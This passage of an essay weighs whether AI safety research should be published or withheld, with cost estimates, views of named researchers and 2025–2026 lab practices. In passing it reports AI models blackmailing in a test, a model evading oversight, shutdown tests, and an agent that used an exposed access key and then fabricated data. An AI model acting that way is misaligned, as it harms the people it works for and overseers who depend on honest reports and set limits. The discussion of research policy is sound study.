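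Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, while Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. A perfect score is better evidence of good behavior in the later models because Anthropic didn't train them on scenarios like those in the test.

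Anthropic wrote the blackmail test, so it could have trained its models against the test without publishing anything. Publishing it lets other companies do the same. A published test may also end up in future models' training data. Kutasov and colleagues guarded against this by experimenting on models that had finished their initial training before the test was published.

Holding back some of a test's questions may not be enough to protect it. The researchers trained the model on newly written scenarios that resembled the test, and its score on the real test still improved greatly. If the hidden questions are similar to the published ones, training will hide the problem on both. The hidden questions have to cover different situations, as the audits that revealed the problem in this case did.

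A popular benchmark, or standard test, can also distract developers from safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. When they are closely linked, a developer can raise the safety score just by building a stronger model. Research on one kind of robustness began with measures that accounted for general capability but later drifted away from them. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue that a difficult test can encourage developers to chase a higher score, although they think this could be useful when the test measures safety.

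Methods for drawing out a model's best performance carry more risk. Testers use them to find out how dangerous a model could be, and anyone else can use them to get better work out of it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models.

Most demonstrations and tests are one-off results, and for these we can be fairly confident that the small field's loss from withholding them outweighs the larger field's capacity to exploit them. A separate reason to withhold part of a test is that models could be trained against it. This reason is stronger when the withheld part would be harder to replace. New questions are easy to produce, since Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios, but new kinds of situations are much harder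 to think of.

### Abstract theory

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Programmers have used it on ordinary software for decades, but in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues judged the methods nowhere near ready for language models or for complex agents that deal with people. They thought that confirming what developers already know about a system was unlikely to advance capabilities, but that some methods might reveal unknown properties.

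Theoretical work like this gives a company little it can put into a product, and few people outside the subject have the background to follow it. Steiner likewise thinks that research on what it means for an AI system to share human values is less useful to other people than practical work, and he wants it to advance faster. A theory is an opening result, because its value lies in later research that may take many years, but most of the people equipped to do that research are in the safety field.

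Leake and MIRI, who work on some of the most abstract problems in AI safety, have favoured the strictest secrecy, partly because ideas about aligned systems can also help people build unaligned ones. Suppose a theory paper has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing dangerous capabilities forward by two years, an expected loss of about 0.7 days. If the paper also saves other theorists a month, and there is a 5% chance that theoretical progress determines when safety methods are ready, the expected gain is 1.5 days. Publishing is then better, unless the chance of bringing capabilities forward is above about one in 500.

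Confidence that the small field's loss dominates is only moderate, because nobody can reliably estimate such a small probability. Confidence is much higher for an ordinary theory paper. If a theory came with a working algorithm, the larger field's capacity to exploit it would dominate instead. The same might happen if AI systems could turn an abstract result into an engineering method, because capabilities researchers would no longer need to understand the result themselves.

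### Can anyone sort results in advance?

Lucius Bushnaq, another alignment researcher whose opinion appears in Hobbhahn and Chan's post, would doubt most of these verdicts. He thinks understanding a network helps alignment and capabilities about equally, and doubts that an author can tell beforehand which results will help one more than the other. In his view, interpretability had done little for capabilities by 2023 mainly because it was still primitive. He thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to program one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected that level of understanding to hugely improve capabilities, since engineers had found current designs largely by guesswork.

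Even if Bushnaq is right that benefits to safety and capabilities rise together, sorting results by type of effect could still work. In the earlier examples, publishing a one-off result broke even when it helped capabilities 50 times as much as safety, but publishing a general speed-up broke even at only 1.6 times. If every result helped capabilities five times as much as safety, authors should publish the one-off results and withhold the speed-ups.

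His claim about prediction is more damaging. Suppose safety researchers have 100 results. Publishing 90 of them would improve the margin by one day each, and publishing the other ten would worsen it by ten days each, so publishing everything makes the margin ten days worse. If authors who sort by kind withhold six of the harmful results and, by mistake, 18 of the useful ones, the margin improves by 32 days. If they withheld 24 results at random, it would be about eight days worse on average. Sorting can therefore help even when it is quite inaccurate, as long as it is better than chance.

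Probes are some evidence for Bushnaq's argument, because they seemed fairly safe in 2023 and two years later researchers were using them to make reasoning more efficient. But his argument is about understanding networks, so it applies mainly to basic findings and detection methods. A report that a model blackmails people, for example, doesn't help anyone program a model by hand. *Safetywashing* can't settle the matter either, because it leaves out research on transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks. Also, a correlation between safety and capability scores would show that stronger models do better on safety tests, not that safety research makes models stronger.

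Casper doubted that mechanistic interpretability was the right category to ask about, since different parts of it have such different consequences. Results within each of the six kinds here also differ in their consequences, so an author who knows that a particular probe would halve the cost of training should ignore the general conclusion about probes.

The kind of result may therefore be a more useful guide for choosing projects, before the author knows what the result will be. This fits Nanda's view that the choice of research matters more than the choice to publish. Casper and Steiner also thought that researchers should mostly avoid work that would be too dangerous to publish. Nanda cared most about the field's culture, and said he would be sad if researchers gained status by making models better instead of understanding them. He also thought that trying to trace every indirect effect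 of a result would be paralysing.

Avoiding a project means losing what safety researchers would have learned from it, so Nanda's advice works best when a safer project would teach them nearly as much. A later post from his team suggests that such projects may often be available. In it, his team argues that most facts about today's models won't be directly useful for future ones, and that the lasting contribution is usually evidence about which research methods work. A researcher who mainly wants to test a method can often do so on a question whose answer wouldn't help anyone train a stronger model.

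| Kind of result | Type of effect | Likely dominant effect | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic findings | Opening result | Exploitation by the large field, through a few important findings (low confidence) | Whether laboratories would soon have found the same things |
| Training methods | Mostly one-off, but some open new lines of work | The small field's loss if the method mainly prevents dangerous behaviour (moderate); exploitation if it greatly improves products (low) | How much extra revenue speeds up capabilities research |
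| Software tools | General speed-up | The small field's loss (fairly high) | Whether the tool also makes training faster or cheaper |
| Detection methods | One-off as detectors, general speed-up when they cut costs | The small field's loss (moderate for deception, lower for a model's certainty) | How much computing they save, and how soon others would find them |
| Evaluations and demonstrations of failure | One-off | The small field's loss (fairly high), with separate harm if developers train against a test | Whether researchers can keep inventing different tests |
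| Abstract theory | Opening result, usually over many years | The small field's loss (moderate) | The small chance that a theory shows how to build much stronger AI |

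## Can a result be shared within the small field and kept from the large one?

An author who fears that a result would help capabilities research can still show it to other safety researchers. If most of them receive it, keeping it from everyone else costs the small field little, and the argument from proportional loss becomes much weaker. Suppose that a result reaches 70% of the safety researchers who would use it, and that each would gain about the same from it:

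loss to the safety field = (1 − 0.7) × full value = 30% of full value

In the earlier one-off example, publication saved the safety field 4.4 hours and the capabilities field 5.3 minutes. If private sharing has already given the result to 70% of the safety researchers who would use it, publishing it saves their field only another 1.3 hours. Publication then breaks even when the result is worth 15 times as much to capabilities as to safety, instead of 50 times. Most ordinary results would still be worth publishing, so private sharing mainly changes the decision for results that clearly favour capabilities.

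The loss also falls on the researchers who are left out. Suppose that authors keep a fifth of the field's results off the Internet, and that a new project needs five earlier results. If the same 70% of researchers see every private result, they can always start the project, while the other 30% have everything they need only 33% of the time. Researchers can therefore start the project about 80% of the time on average, but those left out are no better off than if the authors had shared the private results with nobody.

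### Who sees a result at each step

Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* describes four ways to release a result. The first and narrowest is to send a private document or preprint to a few people who would benefit from it and whom the author trusts to keep it confidential. These circles usually leave out anyone new to the field. One commenter on the post had a nearly finished interpretability paper and offered to send it to the private group first if somebody would supply the link.

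An author can also post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research. Hobbhahn and Chan think these forums probably have the highest proportion of readers who care about alignment of any public venue. Newcomers can read everything there, but academics may never see it, and they don't usually count even a good blog post as research. A popular post can also reach a much wider audience than its author expected. Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule, spread widely among academic interpretability researchers after he wrote about it on Twitter.

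Academics treat a paper as research once it is on arXiv, a free public archive of preprints. Presenting it at a leading conference adds prestige and brings the largest and most mixed audience. Most people who see it there will care more about improving AI systems than about alignment, although Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that alignment researchers may read it more carefully.

Only the private document restricts who can read the result. The three public routes differ in how many people are likely to notice it, but a capabilities engineer who searches for the subject can find a forum post as easily as a conference paper. Posting on a forum therefore limits the audience only if other people aren't interested enough to look.

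The private document may still do much of the good that publication would. Hobbhahn and Chan think most of a project's direct benefits for alignment come from a fairly small community working on similar topics. If 50 people work on a topic, an author with good contacts could email most of them in an afternoon. But the author would lose the recruits, outside criticism and professional credit that a public paper can bring.

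### Soares's closed community

Soares wanted interpretability researchers to share results with each other but not with outsiders, and gave his reasons in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported interpretability research and guessed that it wasn't yet close to any insight that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thought that the field needed to grow and that secrecy would hinder this. But he expected that if researchers ever learned enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find serious capabilities improvements first, so they would need to start working privately before then.

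He therefore proposed a network across organisations, whose members would promise not to use the findings to advance the most capable systems. He admitted that sharing findings less widely would slow research, and said he had no good solution. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the capabilities research that companies and universities were publishing.

The proposal depends on members recognising when to stop publishing, and Bushnaq doubted they could. He also wanted the field to prepare for secrecy early, with confidentiality agreements that might rest only on members' honour, so that researchers would not have to arrange it near the end, when time mattered most.

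A commenter on Soares's post wanted central lists of trusted people and organisations, standard rules for communicating at different levels of security, and perhaps a forum off the public Internet. The commenter accepted that this would make research less efficient. Payor had a more modest idea, a version of LessWrong or arXiv on which authors choose who can read each paper. He couldn't picture it working, and in practice he mostly meant keeping results within a single research group. He acknowledged that this wouldn't help independent researchers or very small organisations.

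Another commenter objected that the researchers most likely to agree to hold back are those who think alignment is difficult, so the fastest progress might then come from teams that like sharing and assume more capable systems will be aligned anyway. This is a stronger objection to leaving capabilities work than to Soares's network, whose members would go on doing research. But a closed network would have less influence on the teams that like sharing, because they couldn't read its best arguments.

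### Does anyone read safety research anyway?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, argued in 2022 that most theoretical work needs no special protection because nobody outside the field pays attention to it. Few ideas work in practice, and those that do can take months to apply, so engineers sensibly wait for a demonstration. He concluded that theorists could mostly write in public as long as they avoided impressive demonstrations, had little reputation outside alignment, and weren't working on anything that would immediately improve capabilities.

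He recommended not publishing results that might improve capabilities directly, and perhaps telling nobody about them. He advised precautions against spies only for the rare result that would give a government an immediate and very large advance. He also warned that an author who relies on obscurity now has to stay obscure later, because a famous researcher's old papers attract new readers.

Chu and Evans's finding that most new papers in large fields get little attention supports part of this. But Byrnes objected in the comments that the people to worry about were the few pioneers looking for the next big idea, rather than the average engineer. These pioneers search obscure literature for the missing piece and recognise it when they find it. Wentworth was largely persuaded, noting that hardly anyone else did technical work on his own subject, abstraction, so a pioneer who searched for it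 could easily find his work.

Another commenter thought relying on obscurity was self-defeating, because the people who build advanced AI won't use alignment research that nobody cares about, and the field won't attract the money and talent it needs to finish the work. Many talented people also want recognition. Wentworth replied that alignment researchers know which questions to ask and can find relevant work without it becoming famous. This seems right for people already in the field, but a student who has never heard of the problem doesn't know what to search for.

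AI systems have weakened the argument from obscurity since 2022, because a laboratory can now have agents search thousands of neglected papers for ideas worth testing. One commenter had already pointed out that a future AI system would have time to read everything, though he thought it mostly good for such systems to learn from alignment research. Wentworth's advice is still reasonable for theory that nobody can turn into an experiment, but much less reasonable for an inexpensive method with public code.

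Stopping publication can also attract attention. A commenter on Wentworth's post described how American and British physicists voluntarily stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov later wrote to Stalin to urge work on an atomic bomb, and cited the sudden silence in foreign journals as evidence of important work. A safety group that abruptly stops publishing on one subject could attract attention in the same way.

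### Where the two fields overlap

A closed safety community has to decide whether to admit people who work at capabilities laboratories. By the estimates given earlier, the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ about 100 of the 600 technical safety researchers, so a community that excluded them could reach at most 83% of the field. If the laboratories employed 300 of 800 researchers, it could reach only about 62%.

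Admitting them brings the result inside the companies that could exploit it fastest. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post pointed out that Anthropic was then the biggest publisher of interpretability research and had made no promise to avoid advancing capabilities. The commenter expected its interpretability researchers to feel some pressure to produce work that excited their colleagues. Another thought the team had almost complete freedom to choose its research. But even a team with full freedom may find it hard to keep a useful idea from colleagues whose problem it would solve.

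The same people often lead research inside and outside the laboratories. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Nanda, Casper and Bushnaq among its co-authors, who include staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as researchers from universities and independent groups. An interpretability network that left out laboratory staff would separate people who already write papers together.

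Choosing members by their concern about AI risk wouldn't solve this, because people can sincerely worry about dangerous capabilities while directing the research that produces them. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement calling for American government support for an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development.

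Results can also spread when researchers change jobs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over 12 months, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Even people who honour every confidentiality agreement may remember which approaches worked, so a secret held at one laboratory will probably influence work at others.

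The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who see a result. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of passing it to an outsider. If 50 people work on a subject and 35 of them see the result, the chance of a leak is about 30%. If 420 people see it, which is 70% of the technical safety field, a leak is almost certain. A result can therefore be shared with most of a small subject's researchers at moderate risk, but it wouldn't stay secret for long if it were shared with most of the field. Wentworth thought people trusted with a result would usually keep quiet to protect their reputations, so 1% may be too high, but he also warned against assuming that everyone in the safety community is careful.

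A leak can be worse than publication. If a private result leaks to only one laboratory, engineers there can use it while safety researchers who weren't given it still can't. Nobody can reverse the leak, because people may have saved copies or may remember how the method works, so an author who learns of it may do best to publish at once.

### What the laboratories did in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind has restricted publication, but reportedly for commercial reasons. According to Nolan, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced stricter review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI to stop competitors from benefiting. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher on the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper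 for general use now."

Researchers also said the company had held back research that showed Google's models performing poorly and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such research includes the demonstrations of failure that most clearly help safety researchers. A company protecting its products may therefore withhold some of the results that an author trying to widen the safety margin would publish first.

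These accounts come largely from unnamed researchers, and Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. It also didn't suppress all such work, since Nanda's team there published its shutdown tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro later in 2025, although the team's explanation of the results was fairly reassuring. Nolan adds that the tighter rules may have made the company less attractive to researchers. In 2023 it hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and it now hires about two.

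OpenAI has published unflattering findings about its own systems. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI tested the ability of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, to evade oversight and said the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes other failures that OpenAI disclosed, including an agent that used an exposed access key to look for historical data during training, failed to retrieve the data and made it up.

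Anthropic's stated policy favours publishing safety methods. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he wanted other companies to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic published, to reduce the risk from the whole industry's models. He also wanted the public to see detailed analyses of risk. In August 2026 the company released a redacted risk report, which Amodei links to in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Redaction lets a company warn of a danger without publishing details that would help someone exploit it, but outside researchers can't check what the company removes.

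In that September essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. They can publish what they find, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. A laboratory can therefore give selected outsiders access to private work, but these evaluators are there to check the company's safety practices, not to pass useful research on to other safety groups.

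The companies have also begun to work together. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was discussing safety with Anthropic and Google. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* dates the talks to a July proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a standards body. The three companies hoped to launch their own body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave no details about their joint work, so outsiders can't tell whether they exchange research results.

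OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Mint reported that, under the proposed terms, each company would use the other's models through an ordinary software connection and keep none of the data from the tests. Each could find failures in the other's models without learning how they were trained. Deleting the test data makes this kind of sharing easier to contain than the exchange of a new idea, which researchers would remember.

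Competition law may limit such arrangements. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers have warned that coordination between the big laboratories could count as restricting output under American law. Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption for safety work, while Lehane thought the companies didn't need one. An agreement to withhold a profitable technique would probably raise more legal difficulty than an exchange of safety tests.

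Sharing between laboratories is almost the opposite of Soares's network, because the most powerful capabilities groups would see the results while independent safety researchers and smaller companies would not. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has complained that the leading laboratories' safety proposals could let them set the rules for everyone else. A researcher who develops a training method that prevents dangerous behaviour mainly wants those laboratories to see it, but people who favour secrecy are trying to keep them from seeing basic findings that might lead to stronger models.

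### What a six-month delay costs

An author can also withhold a result for a fixed time and then publish it. The earlier example of a general speed-up shows how much this might help. A tool makes safety research 0.1% faster and capabilities research 0.2% faster when eight years of safety work and five years of capabilities work remain. In this version, the private circle includes 70% of the safety researchers who would use the tool, and nobody leaks or rediscovers it.

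| Decision | Safety gains | Capabilities gains | Change in the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 70 hours | 87 hours | 17 hours worse |
| Tell nobody for six months, then publish | 66 hours | 79 hours | 13 hours worse |
| Share privately for six months, then publish | 69 hours | 79 hours | 10 hours worse |
| Share privately and never publish | 49 hours | 0 | 49 hours better |
| Tell nobody, ever | 0 | 0 | none |

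With a six-month delay, the safety field loses about four hours and the capabilities field about nine. The delay prevents only a quarter of the harm that publication does to the margin, because the capabilities field still has four and a half years to use the tool. Sharing the tool privately within the safety field during the delay avoids most of that field's loss. Permanent private sharing looks far better than the other options, but it works only if dozens of people keep the secret for years and no laboratory has the same idea in that time.

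For an ordinary one-off result, a six-month delay has little effect on either field. It matters only if somebody needs the result during that time and has to repeat the work. If each field is equally likely to need the result at any point in its remaining work, the chance of this happening is about 6% for safety and 10% for capabilities. In the earlier example, safety would lose about 16 minutes on average and capabilities about half a minute, so the author would accept a small loss to safety for no useful gain.

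A delay does much more harm when other safety work has to wait for the result, unless the people working on the next step see it privately.

H3, the first design to build on the induction-heads paper, came out nine months after it. If the paper had been shared only with safety researchers for six months before publication, they might have had 15 months with the finding before H3 came out. If the finding had been kept from everyone, H3 might have appeared later, but safety researchers would have started later too.

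Six months is also a long time in AI development. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla that the best models anyone can download are a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If a company embargoes a warning about its newest model for six months, equally capable models may already be freely available when the warning appears. People will also have been using the faulty model all that time. Demonstrations of failure are therefore poorly suited to a long embargo, though a developer may need a few weeks to fix a fault that criminals could exploit.

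A delay may be most useful for finding out whether a result is dangerous. Wentworth expected most secrecy to last only long enough for the author to test whether an idea improves capabilities. Waiting has some value even when the result will probably prove harmless, because the author can still publish later but can't undo publication.

In the earlier example of 100 results, publishing all of them made the margin 22 days worse, and withholding only the dangerous one made it 18 days better. If six months of private testing had an even chance of identifying the dangerous result, the margin would be about three days worse on average. Roughly one of those days comes from the delay to safety research while it waits for the other 99 results.

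A reliable test is hard to get because most safety groups can't afford to try an idea on a very large model. They could ask a laboratory to run the experiment, but they would have to show it the idea first.
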